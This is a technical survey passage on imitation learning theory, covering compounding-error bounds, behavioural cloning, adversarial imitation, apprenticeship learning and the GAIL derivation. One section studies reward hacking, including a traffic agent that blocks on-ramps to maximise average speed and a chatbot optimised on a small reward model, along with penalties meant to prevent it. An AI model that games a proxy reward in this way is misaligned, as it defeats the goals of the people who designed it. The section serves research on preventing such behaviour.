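*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) proves the same bounds by inverting a matrix. It uses total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance, so its bound on returns has an extra factor of 2.

*Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Chen, Giammarino and colleagues, 2024) extends the bound on state occupancy to episodes of fixed length and applies it to successive versions of one learner, rather than to a learner and an expert. If each update changes the actions only slightly, data from recent versions have nearly the same distribution as data from the current one. The learner can reuse this data as long as the number of versions it draws on grows more slowly than the square root of the total number of updates.

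### A one per cent slip

An expert stays in a good state forever. A learner does the same, except that at each step it slips with probability 0.01 into a bad state that it can never leave. The probability that it is still in the good state at step t is 0.99^t. With γ = 0.99,

d(good) = 0.01 Σ_t 0.99^t × 0.99^t = 0.01/(1 − 0.9801) ≈ 0.50

The learner chooses the expert's action 99 times out of 100 in the only state that the expert visits, yet half of the learner's occupancy is in the bad state. The table also includes two smaller slip probabilities. The reward is 1 per step in the good state and −1 in the bad one, and the expert's return is 100.

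| Slip probability | d(good) | L1 distance | Bound ε/(1−γ) | Loss of return | Bound ε/(1−γ)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.503 | 1.005 | 2 | 99.5 | 200 |
| 0.001 | 0.910 | 0.182 | 0.2 | 18.0 | 20 |
| 0.0001 | 0.990 | 0.0198 | 0.02 | 1.96 | 2 |

For small slips the bounds are almost exact, so no better general bound in terms of ε exists. Researchers call this growth compounding error.

The damage depends on how long the learner stays in the bad state. If it returned with probability 0.5 at each step, a one per cent chance of slipping would still leave 98 per cent of its occupancy in the good state. But the expert never enters the bad state, so its demonstrations don't show how to leave it.

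### Cloning against matching

Behavioural cloning fits the expert's action in each demonstrated state, so it controls ε. Adversarial imitation trains a second model, the discriminator, to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's, and rewards the learner when the discriminator classifies its pairs as the expert's, so it controls a distance between the occupancy measures. Xu and colleagues' bound on the loss of return is quadratic in the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) for cloning and linear for adversarial imitation. The original adversarial method minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence D between the two measures, for which the linear bound is 2√2 R_max √D/(1−γ).

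They construct a process with one decision to show that the quadratic rate can occur. From the start state, action a_1 leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and a_2 leads to a state that gives −1 at every step. The expert takes a_1 with probability 0.9 and the learner with probability 0.85. The learner's expected return is therefore lower by 0.1γ/(1−γ), or 9.9 at γ = 0.99. The start state has an occupancy of only 1−γ, so the average action difference is ε = 0.1(1−γ) and the bound ε/(1−γ)² is 10.

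The example supports the quadratic rate for the average action difference. Xu and colleagues state the theorem for cloning with a different measure of error, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the expert's and the learner's action probabilities. Their bound uses the square root of this divergence. For the same example, it is about 295, which is larger than the greatest possible loss of 200.

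The comparison also assumes a different kind of error for each method. The linear bound for adversarial imitation assumes that the learner's occupancy measure is already close to the expert's, which means the learner has avoided compounding error. To get that close, the learner has to act in the environment and see where its own mistakes lead, which cloning doesn't require. Xu and colleagues note that the result does not make adversarial imitation better overall.

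A weak discriminator can also miss differences. For example, one that can represent only constant functions cannot distinguish any two measures. Xu and colleagues show that the linear bound still holds if the true reward is a weighted sum of functions that the discriminator can represent, plus a constant, but the bound grows with the total size of the weights. Using a richer set of functions reduces the weights needed but requires more data.

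The experiments covered three simulated locomotion tasks, with three expert trajectories each and several discount factors. As the effective horizon grew, behavioural cloning fell behind adversarial imitation. With many demonstrations, cloning was competitive again because its action error became very small. Three trajectories per task and three random seeds are limited evidence, but the trend agrees with the theory.

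Xu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to learned models of an environment. A model picks the next state much as a policy picks an action, so one-step prediction errors compound in the same way. Matching the distribution of triples of state, action and next state reduces the dependence on model error from quadratic to linear. With 20 trajectories per task, their adversarially trained models predicted the return of the data-collecting policy more accurately on all three tasks.

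### When cloning avoids the quadratic penalty

The bound R_max ε/(1−γ)² does not specify how small ε becomes with a given amount of data. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) addresses this for episodes of T steps, where T plays the role of 1/(1−γ). Under the standard analysis, cloning needs a number of demonstrations proportional to T². The paper shows that a number proportional to T is often enough if the learner chooses the policy that gives the demonstrated actions the highest probability. This is equivalent to minimizing the logarithmic loss, which practitioners already commonly do, including for language models.

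In a simple version of the argument, the expert is deterministic and there are K deterministic candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. The learner picks a candidate that matches the expert's actions in all N demonstrated episodes. Let q be the probability that a candidate would choose a different action from the expert at least once during an expert episode.

- Until the first disagreement, the two policies produce the same episode. If total reward lies between 0 and R, the candidate's expected loss is therefore at most Rq, however many mistakes follow the first.
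- A candidate agrees with all N demonstrations with probability (1−q)^N, which is at most e^(−qN). With probability at least 1−δ, then, every surviving candidate has q ≤ ln(K/δ)/N.

The expected loss is at most R ln(K/δ)/N. With K = 1,000 candidates, N = 200 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, it is at most 5 per cent of R for episodes of any length. Foster and colleagues prove a bound of this form, with a larger constant, that also allows stochastic candidates.

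The older analysis bounded the average error per step by about ln(K/δ)/N and assumed that each error lost the reward for the whole episode. These two worst cases can't occur together. Errors concentrated in the same few episodes lose reward only in those episodes, while the demonstrations are likely to expose errors spread over many episodes. In the slip example, ten demonstrations of 100 steps contain 1,000 decisions to stay. A candidate that slips one per cent of the time gives this record a probability of 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, while the correct candidate gives it a probability of 1.

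The two papers' results are consistent. Xu and colleagues' bound for deterministic policies requires a number of independent state-action pairs proportional to 1/(1−γ)². Foster and colleagues require a number of episodes proportional to T, each with T pairs, so the total number of pairs is proportional to T². This is the same scaling, with the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) in place of T.

The gain depends on the expert and the set of candidates. The table below gives the order of the loss when each step's reward is between 0 and 1, so R = T.

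| Situation | Order of the loss |
|---|---|
| Deterministic expert, policy shares its parameters across steps | T ln K / N |
| Deterministic expert, separate parameters for each step, K_1 candidates per step | T² ln K_1 / N |
| Random expert, shared parameters, worst case | T √(ln K / N) |
| Random expert, shared parameters, one action changes the expected total by at most b | b √(T ln K / N) + T ln K / N |

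With separate parameters for each time step, the learner must learn T different decision rules, and each demonstration contains only one example of each. With a stochastic expert, a demonstration that differs from the learner's usual choice no longer proves the learner wrong. The number of demonstrations needed then grows with T² in the worst case. Foster and colleagues show that this is unavoidable, even if the learner can ask the expert what to do in states the learner reaches.

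DAgger, a 2011 method designed to prevent compounding error, relies on such questions. Foster and colleagues find that questions cannot improve the rate for deterministic experts in general either, because no method achieves a loss below order T/N in one of their two-state examples. Questions do help when each step has its own parameters and the learner can recover from mistakes. They can also help when the expert's early behaviour is complicated but correcting for a poor copy of it is easy.

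All of this assumes that one of the candidates is the expert's policy. If even the best candidate has an average error per step that more data cannot remove, the loss can include that error multiplied by RT, which brings back the quadratic penalty. The assumption often fails in practice, because many experts are people whose decisions no candidate reproduces exactly.

In the experiments of Foster and colleagues, it held by construction because the expert and learner had the same network architecture. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's total was at most 1 at every episode length. Longer episodes did not noticeably increase the loss in a simulated walking task or an Atari game, but the loss grew with length in a task of closing brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to the expert, which needed a more complex network for longer sequences.

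Work on imitation still uses the bounds that take ε as given. In 2026 Bergerault and colleagues stated both for n players with rewards between −1 and 1. The bound for cloning is nε/(1−γ)², where ε is the largest average action error of any player. The bound for matching the occupancy measure is the L1 distance divided by 1−γ. Both remain correct, and the 2024 result concerns how quickly data can reduce ε.

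### Staying close to a trusted policy

The difference between close action probabilities and close occupancy measures also matters when an agent optimises a flawed reward. Designers often use a proxy, a reward that stands in for what they want. Reward hacking is when an agent scores well on the proxy but badly on the true reward. A common safeguard is to penalise the agent for departing from a trusted policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that the penalty should compare the occupancy measures of the agent's policy and the trusted policy instead of their action probabilities.

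They call a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation c with the true reward across the state-action pairs that the trusted policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true return than the trusted policy achieves. In their traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes under normal driving. But an agent that maximises average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps never arrive.

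Let d_0 be the trusted policy's occupancy measure and d the new policy's. Measure each gain as the increase in average reward from d_0 to d, in units of that reward's standard deviation under d_0. The theorem is

true gain ≥ (1/c) [proxy gain − √((1−c²) χ²)]

where χ² = Σ_{s,a} d(s,a)²/d_0(s,a) − 1 is the chi-squared divergence. To prove it, rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under d_0. The proxy is then c times the true reward plus √(1−c²) times a remainder u, which has variance 1 and no correlation with the true reward. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving from d_0 to d can raise the average of u by at most √χ². Subtracting this largest possible contribution from the proxy gain and dividing by c gives the theorem.

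With c = 0.5 and χ² = 1, the theorem rules out reward hacking only if the proxy gain exceeds 0.87 standard deviations. If the new policy visits any state-action pair that the trusted policy never visits, χ² is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a guarantee of this kind. The slip example illustrates the reason. Suppose that the trusted policy slips into the bad state with probability 0.0001 per step and the new one with probability 0.01, at γ = 0.99. The occupancy of the bad state rises from 1 to 50 per cent. The four penalties that Laidlaw and colleagues compare, the KL and chi-squared divergences applied to actions or to occupancy measures, have these values:

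| Divergence | Actions, averaged over the new policy's states | Occupancy measure |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.018 | 1.6 |
| Chi-squared | 0.49 | 25 |

The chi-squared divergence is more sensitive than KL to large increases in a pair's occupancy because it squares d before dividing by d_0. If a pair's occupancy rises from 0.001 to 0.1, it adds 10 to the chi-squared sum but only 0.46 to the KL sum.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. Besides traffic, they used a pandemic simulation whose proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, an insulin controller whose proxy is the cost of treatment, and a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes and gets a false bonus for standing in a sprinkler. The fifth was a chatbot trained on the scores of a small reward model, with a larger model's scores as the true reward. The table shows the median true reward (higher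 is better) over five runs, with each penalty at its best strength.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
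| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

The penalties on actions and on occupancy differ most clearly in the insulin results. Doses slightly smaller than the trusted policy's push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range over time. Penalties on actions barely change with the smaller doses, while penalties on occupancy reflect the change in glucose. In traffic the penalties differ little. For the chatbot they coincide, because the whole answer counts as one action and the episode then ends. Laidlaw and colleagues expected them to differ for language models that act over many turns or use tools.

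These results somewhat overstate how well each penalty would work in practice, because its strength was chosen using the true reward, which a designer would not have. The occupancy penalties also need an estimate of d/d_0, which Laidlaw and colleagues get from a discriminator, as in adversarial imitation.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, replace the penalty with a direct search for the policy that does best under the worst true reward compatible with the correlation c. They find that this worst case is

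true gain = c × proxy gain − √((1−c²)(χ² − (proxy gain)²))

The new formula follows from splitting the true reward into c times the proxy plus an uncorrelated remainder, the reverse of the earlier split. With c = 0.5, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 4, the worst case is a loss of 1.00, while the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues guarantees only that the loss is at most 1.46. Both expressions are positive exactly when the proxy gain exceeds √((1−c²) χ²). The new formula therefore rules out reward hacking for the same policies as the theorem, but it also gives the exact size of the worst case.

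Liu and colleagues also found that the original discriminator was undertrained. The resulting policies sometimes visited state-action pairs that the trusted policy never visits, where the correlation does not limit how bad the true reward can be. They trained the discriminator for longer and compared their policies with those of the earlier chi-squared method. The worst-case figures are in standard deviations under the trusted policy and exclude the unvisited pairs.

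| Environment | Worst case, earlier method | Worst case, new method | True reward, trusted policy | True reward, earlier method | True reward, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −268 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −5,310,000 | −63 | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 |
| Insulin | −27.5 | −1.7 | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 |
| Tomatoes | −1.51 | −1.37 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
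| Chatbot | −1.84 | −0.10 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

The worst case improved in all five environments, but the earlier method still earned more true reward in the traffic, tomato and chatbot environments. In the pandemic simulation it fell below the trusted policy, which counts as reward hacking under the 2024 definition.

The very large worst-case losses come from hypothetical rewards that put large penalties on state-action pairs with a tiny d_0, and few real objectives do that. When Liu and colleagues restricted the rewards to weighted sums of the proxy's features, such as speed and the distance between cars, the worst case in the pandemic simulation was −2.41 for the earlier method and −1.11 for the new one. A version they trained specifically against such sums reached +0.65.

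The designer must also choose c without knowing the true reward. In the tomato environment, the new method earned a true reward of 8.24 with c set to 0.4, but only 0.16 at 0.7 and 0.13 at 0.1. The trusted policy earned 5.96. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value, around 0.3 to 0.4.

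## How do apprenticeship learning and inverse reinforcement learning become occupancy matching?

An imitator usually has demonstrations but no reward function. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives driving as an example: a good driver trades off speed, following distance, lane choice and many other factors, but few drivers could state the exact weights. One solution is to look for a policy that does nearly as well as the expert under every reward function in a class that probably contains the true one. The learner's worst shortfall in return over such a class depends only on the learner's and expert's occupancy measures, and for most classes it is a distance between them.

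### The class of rewards determines the distance

Let d_E be the expert's occupancy measure and d the learner's. By the formula for the difference between two returns, the worst shortfall over a class F of rewards is

gap(F) = max over r in F of Σ_{s,a} [d_E(s,a) − d(s,a)] r(s,a) / (1−γ)

A larger class can detect more differences between the measures. Suppose the expert is the warehouse robot's original policy and the learner never tries to leave the floor. At γ = 0.5, the expert's occupancy measure has entries 0.45, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.20, and the learner's has entries 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. The gap depends on the class as follows.

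| Rewards in the class | What the gap measures | Gap for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| w for each step on the floor, with w between −1 and 1 | difference in floor occupancy | 0 |
| w_1 for each step on the floor plus w_2 for each attempt to move, with w_1² + w_2² ≤ 1 | Euclidean distance between two discounted totals | 0.5 |
| rewards that change by at most 1 when either the state or the action changes | Wasserstein distance | 0.5 |
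| all rewards between −1 and 1 | L1 distance | 1 |
| all rewards of any size | whether the measures are equal | infinite |

In the first, third and fourth rows, the gap is the named quantity divided by 1−γ. In the second row, it is the Euclidean distance itself, because discounted totals already include the factor 1/(1−γ). All five classes contain the negative of each of their rewards, so the gap is never negative. If a class leaves out some of these negatives, the gap can be below zero, meaning the learner earns more than the expert under every reward in the class.

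### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of k known features, such as whether the car has just collided with another. The features lie between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the unknown weights add up to at most 1. Each policy has a vector of k numbers, which are the discounted totals of the features, averaged over runs. The policy's expected return is the weighted sum of these totals. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, if the learner's vector is within a Euclidean distance ε of the expert's, their expected returns differ by at most ε for any allowed weights.

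The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It then repeatedly finds the weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the largest margin, and computes an optimal policy for those weights. It stops when the margin is at most ε. At that point, some mixture of the policies has feature totals within ε of the expert's. A simpler version, the projection method, keeps a running mixture and sets the weights to the difference between the expert's feature totals and the mixture's.

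For the robot, let the features be steps on the floor and attempts to move. The expert's totals are 0.5 and 1.

1. The robot starts by always staying at the dock, with totals 0 and 0. The distance to the expert is 1.12, and the new weights are 0.5 and 1.
2. The best policy for these weights always moves, with totals 0.89 and 2. Mixing it with the starting policy in the proportions 0.51 to 0.49 reduces the distance to 0.051. The mixture now has too little time on the floor and too many moves, so the new weights are 0.046 and −0.021.
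3. The best policy for these weights goes to the floor at once and stays there. Giving it a share of about 9 per cent reduces the distance to 0.019.

The resulting mixture has an occupancy measure of about 0.448, 0.302, 0.043 and 0.207, close to the expert's in every entry. Two features are enough to determine the robot's measure because it has only two degrees of freedom once it satisfies the flow equations. In a large environment, a few features leave most of the measure undetermined.

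Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of iterations grows at most in proportion to k log k for fixed ε and γ. In a grid of 128 by 128 cells with 64 features, both versions approached the expert's totals within 30 iterations, the projection method slightly faster. Abbeel and Ng also point out that the algorithm does not necessarily find the expert's true weights. Its guarantee comes from matching the totals.

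### A game against the worst reward

Matching the expert's totals keeps the learner's performance close to the expert's, even when the expert does badly. Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) removed the upper limit on the learner's performance by assuming that the designer knows whether each feature helps or hurts. For example, a driver may not know how much a collision matters compared with speed, but knows that collisions are bad. If every feature is defined so that more of it is better, the weights are non-negative and can be scaled to add up to 1.

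The problem is then a zero-sum game. The learner picks a policy to maximise its advantage over the expert, and an opponent picks the weights to minimise it:

v\* = max over policies, min over weights, of (learner's return − expert's return)

Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that v\* stays the same if the opponent must choose its weights before the learner chooses a policy. The learner can then use an optimal policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the expert's, so v\* cannot be negative. It is positive whenever some policy beats the expert on every feature.

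Syed and Schapire solve the game with an algorithm that raises the weight of each feature on which the learner does worse than the expert. The number of iterations grows with log k instead of k log k. They tested it in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove slowly and deliberately badly, with 2.23 collisions and 8 departures from the road per second. The projection method reproduced all of this. The game algorithm drove at medium speed with no collisions or departures, as it also did without an expert.

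When designers don't know whether a feature raises or lowers the reward, they can include both the feature and its negative. If they do this for every feature, v\* is zero and the learner has to match the expert's totals again.

### The linear program

Syed and colleagues replaced the iterations with a single linear program whose variables are the entries of d and a number B. Let r_1, …, r_k be the basis rewards, and let V_i be an estimate of the expert's return under r_i. With the factor 1−γ included in d, the program is:

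maximise B, subject to

- B ≤ Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) r_i(s,a) / (1−γ) − V_i, for each basis reward i
- Σ_a d(s′,a) = (1−γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s,a) d(s,a), for each state s′
- d(s,a) ≥ 0, for each state and action

The first constraint makes B a lower bound on the learner's advantage under every basis reward, and therefore under every weighted average of them. The other two ensure that d is an occupancy measure. Dividing each entry of the solution d by the total for its state gives a stationary policy. If every V_i is within ε of its true value, this policy's return is at least the expert's plus v\* − 2ε.

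The robot example shows how the learner can beat the expert. One basis reward is 1 for each step on the floor, and the other is 1 for each step on which the robot stays put and saves its battery. The expert's returns are 0.5 and 1. The solution is d = (0.25, 0.375, 0.375, 0) with B = 0.25, so the learner leaves the dock with probability 0.6 and never tries to leave the floor. Its returns are 0.75 and 1.25, which is 0.25 better than the expert for any weighting of the two goals. The learner can do better because the expert's attempts to leave the floor serve neither goal. If the negatives of the two rewards were also possible, B would be 0 and the only solution would be the expert's own measure.

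Syed and colleagues compared running times on grids where the true reward depended on the region. Each figure is the average time in seconds, over ten trials, to find a policy that achieved at least 95 per cent of the expert's return. The game algorithm used policy iteration, a standard planning method.

| Grid | Basis rewards | Game algorithm | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 5.8 | 1.5 |
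| 24 × 24 | 576 | 75.8 | 1.9 |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 1,402 | 11.1 |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,470 | 589 |

The linear program was less successful when the expert was poor. In the driving simulator, Syed and colleagues used three experts, each optimal for one basis reward and mediocre on the other two. The fast expert's return, averaged over 10,000 random weightings of the rewards, was 8.25. Learning from that expert, the linear program averaged 8.84 and the game algorithm 9.83. The order was the same for the other two experts. No policy can beat an expert on the reward for which that expert is optimal, so B cannot exceed zero. Any policy that equals the expert on that reward and is no worse on the others therefore solves the program, and the objective does not distinguish better solutions from worse ones.

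### Inverse reinforcement learning as a matching problem

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward under which the expert's behaviour would be optimal. Ho and Ermon (2016) prove in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that when this reward is used only to train a new policy, the whole procedure amounts to matching the policy's occupancy measure to the expert's.

They work with costs c(s,a), which are negative rewards. A cost of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so optimality alone says little about the expert. Their starting point is therefore maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the agent also values randomness in its actions. The causal entropy of a policy is

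Ent(π) = −Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) ln π(a|s)

(Ho and Ermon omit the factor 1−γ from the measure. Including it multiplies their whole objective by 1−γ, which changes no optimum once the penalty below is rescaled in the same way.) The procedure has two stages:

- Inverse reinforcement learning chooses the cost c that maximises min_π [Σ d(s,a) c(s,a) − Ent(π)] − Σ d_E(s,a) c(s,a) − ψ(c).
- Reinforcement learning then finds the policy that minimises Σ d(s,a) c(s,a) − Ent(π) for that cost.

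The first stage favours costs under which the expert does well and other policies do badly. The function ψ is a convex regulariser that penalises implausible costs.

**If the first stage has an optimal cost, the two stages together produce the policy that minimises ψ\*(d − d_E) − Ent(π), where ψ\*(x) is the maximum over all costs c of Σ x(s,a) c(s,a) − ψ(c).**

The function ψ\*, called the convex conjugate of ψ, is the penalty on the difference between the two measures. The proof has five steps.

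1. Replace policies by measures. Every table d that satisfies the flow equations belongs to a policy, and by the uniqueness theorem it fixes that policy in the visited states, which are the only ones that affect the cost or the entropy. The entropy then becomes a function of the measure, Ent(d) = −Σ d(s,a) ln[d(s,a)/d(s)]. The flow equations are linear, so the set of measures is convex.

2. Show that Ent(d) is strictly concave. By the log-sum inequality, the entropy of an average of two measures is at least the average of their entropies. The two are equal only if the policies agree in every state that both visit. Such policies agree in the start states, so they reach the same next states, agree there too, and so on. Their measures are therefore the same.

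3. Write both stages with one function, L(d,c) = −Ent(d) − ψ(c) + Σ [d(s,a) − d_E(s,a)] c(s,a). This is convex in d and concave in c, and the set of measures is convex, closed and bounded. The minimax theorem therefore gives max_c min_d L = min_d max_c L. The left side is the first stage.

4. Carry out the inner maximum on the right side. By the definition of ψ\*, it equals ψ\*(d − d_E) − Ent(d), the objective in the theorem.

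5. Connect the two solutions. The optimal cost from the first stage and the optimal measure from step 4 form a saddle point of L, so this measure minimises L for that cost. The second stage minimises the same function of d. Because the function is strictly convex, it has only one minimiser, and the second stage must arrive at the same measure.

The change from policies to measures is essential because expected cost is not a convex function of a policy's action probabilities, so the minimax theorem does not apply to them directly. Ho and Ermon quote the uniqueness theorem without its restriction to visited states, but their proof needs only the restricted version. The result therefore determines the learner's behaviour only in the states the learner visits.

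### Costs as Lagrange multipliers

Suppose ψ is constant, so all costs are equally acceptable. If d differs from d_E in any entry, a large enough cost on that entry makes the sum in ψ\* arbitrarily large. The penalty is therefore infinite unless d = d_E, so the learner has to match the expert's measure exactly.

The costs are then the Lagrange multipliers of the constraints d(s,a) = d_E(s,a). An algorithm can solve a reinforcement learning problem at the current costs, raise the cost of each state-action pair that the learner visits more than the expert does, lower the cost of each pair it visits less, and repeat. Ho and Ermon describe classic inverse reinforcement learning as this kind of dual ascent on a matching problem.

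For the robot, one solution is the set of costs −ln π_E(a|s), which are 0.51 for staying at the dock, 0.92 for moving from it, 1.61 for staying on the floor and 0.22 for trying to leave it. With these costs, the learner's objective is its average KL divergence from the expert's action probabilities, which is zero for the expert's policy and positive for any policy with a different measure. These costs only restate the expert's policy, so a reward that reproduces behaviour perfectly may carry no information about the behaviour's purpose. Other costs work too, because the flow equations make some of the matching constraints redundant.

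A learner with an entropy bonus takes every action with positive probability when costs are finite. It can therefore match an expert that never takes some available action in a visited state only in the limit, as the cost of that action grows without bound.

Exact matching is impractical in large environments because it imposes one constraint per state-action pair, and a finite set of demonstrations sets most of the target values to zero. Restricting the costs to a limited class makes the problem manageable. If ψ is zero on the class and infinite outside it, ψ\* is the worst-case gap from the start of this section, up to the factor 1−γ. Abbeel and Ng's method and the game therefore correspond to particular choices of ψ, apart from the entropy term. Ho and Ermon use this to explain why such methods can fail to imitate the expert. If no cost in the class explains the expert well, the class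 cannot contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour.

### Generative adversarial imitation

Ho and Ermon wanted a penalty that permits a wide range of costs but doesn't insist on an exact match. They chose

ψ(c) = Σ_{s,a} d_E(s,a) g(c(s,a)), with g(c) = −c − ln(1 − e^c)

for negative costs, and infinity for all others. For each pair, the expression inside ψ\* becomes

(d − d_E) c − d_E g(c) = d c + d_E ln(1 − e^c)

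Writing D = e^c, which lies between 0 and 1, gives

ψ\*(d − d_E) = max over D of Σ_{s,a} [d(s,a) ln D(s,a) + d_E(s,a) ln(1 − D(s,a))]

This is the best score a classifier can achieve when it estimates the probability D that a state-action pair came from the learner. The best classifier is D = d/(d + d_E). Substituting it into the formula gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the measures, up to a constant factor and an additive constant. The divergence is zero only when the measures are equal.

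For the robot that never tries to leave the floor, the best classifier gives 0.53 for staying at the dock, 0.45 for moving from it, 0.83 for staying on the floor and 0 for trying to leave it. The corresponding costs ln D are −0.64, −0.79, −0.18 and minus infinity. The learner thus has a strong incentive to try leaving the floor, the one thing that the expert does and it doesn't. In practice the classifier is the discriminator, a neural network whose output stays above zero. Training repeats three steps:

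1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs.
2. Adjust the discriminator to separate these pairs from the expert's.
3. Improve the policy with a reinforcement learning step that uses ln D as the cost. The step is small, so that noise in the estimates cannot change the policy too much.

The 2016 experiments covered nine simulated control tasks. The experts were policies that Ho and Ermon had trained on the true costs, and each demonstration supplied about 50 state-action pairs. The table gives average returns on six of the tasks with the smallest number of demonstrations. The features column uses Abbeel and Ng's reward class, and the game column uses Syed and Schapire's.

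| Task and demonstrations | Expert | Behavioural cloning | Features | Game | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, 4 | −4.1 | −11.0 | – | – | −67.2 |
| HalfCheetah, 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 |
| Hopper, 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 |
| Walker, 4 | 6,717 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 |
| Ant, 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid, 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 |

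The adversarial method came close to the expert on most tasks, but not on Reacher, where a robot arm reaches for a target. Cloning did better there. On Ant, a four-legged walker, both methods with restricted rewards did worse than random actions, which scored −70. Much of the adversarial method's advantage came from making better use of scarce data, since cloning reached 3,719 on HalfCheetah with 25 demonstrations.

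For these results, Ho and Ermon set the weight of the entropy term to zero on every task except Reacher, although their proof relies on the term to make the solution unique. Without the term, the expert's occupancy measure is still the only one with zero divergence if the discriminator is perfect, so the method has the same target.

The method needed far more interaction with the environment than demonstration data. Training on Humanoid used 1,500 rounds of 50,000 state-action pairs, or 75 million in all, about as many as training an expert from the true cost. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the reinforcement learning problem inside the loop. In the worst case, the number of action sequences the learner has to explore grows exponentially with episode length. Starting the learner from states in the demonstrations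 makes this growth polynomial, but the loss of return can then grow with the square of episode length, as it can for behavioural cloning. Swamy and colleagues therefore mix these starts with ordinary ones, and their method learned faster than standard inverse reinforcement learning on continuous control tasks.

### Other divergences

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is one of the f-divergences, which compare two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities at each point. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the divergence of d_E from d is Σ d(s,a) f(d_E(s,a)/d(s,a)). *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (2022) describes how each f gives a different training objective for the discriminator, whose optimal output is f′(d_E/d). Reverse KL, the average of ln(d/d_E) under the learner's measure, gives the objective of adversarial inverse reinforcement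 learning (2017).

All these divergences are zero when the measures are equal, so the choice between them matters only when the learner can't match the expert exactly. Suppose an expert avoids an obstacle by steering 10 degrees to the left or to the right with equal probability, and the learner's steering angle has to follow a normal distribution. Cloning maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations, which gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 degrees, so the learner is most likely to drive almost straight at the obstacle. Reverse KL heavily penalises actions that the expert rarely takes, so it favours a narrow distribution on one side. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) recommends reverse KL for this reason, since in many tasks copying one of the expert's solutions is enough.

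*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour et al., 2019) attributes most of inverse reinforcement learning's advantage over cloning in simulated control tasks to matching the distribution of states, which cloning does not do directly. The paper also reports training agents in a simulated arm-pushing task to match state distributions specified by hand, with no demonstrations or rewards.

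f-divergences give little guidance when the measures barely overlap. If a learner's path is one metre from the expert's, the Jensen-Shannon divergence has its maximum value, and it has the same value at ten metres. The Wasserstein distance is ten times as large in the second case. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods that use it. In the terms of this section, such methods take the worst case over rewards that change gradually between similar state-action pairs. This requires a measure of similarity, and Zhu and colleagues stress that the outcome depends heavily on choosing a suitable one. For a robot in a maze, for instance, two points on opposite sides of a wall are close in a straight line but far apart for the robot.

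Some of these methods train a discriminator-like critic, as the adversarial method does. Others compute how to move the learner's distribution onto the expert's and use the negative of each state's transport cost as its reward. Optimal Transport Reward labelling (OTR) labels recorded trajectories that lack rewards in this way, so that an ordinary offline algorithm can learn from them. It compares the states in two trajectories without discounting them, so it does not match discounted occupancy measures. It also ignores the order of the states.

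### Matching without further interaction

Other offline methods estimate the ratio between the desired occupancy measure and that of a fixed dataset. Chu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*, build on one of these, DemoDICE. It uses a few expert demonstrations and a larger dataset of mixed quality with measure d_U, and maximises

−KL(d‖d_E) − α KL(d‖d_U) = Σ d(s,a) ln[d_E(s,a)/d_U(s,a)] − (1+α) KL(d‖d_U)

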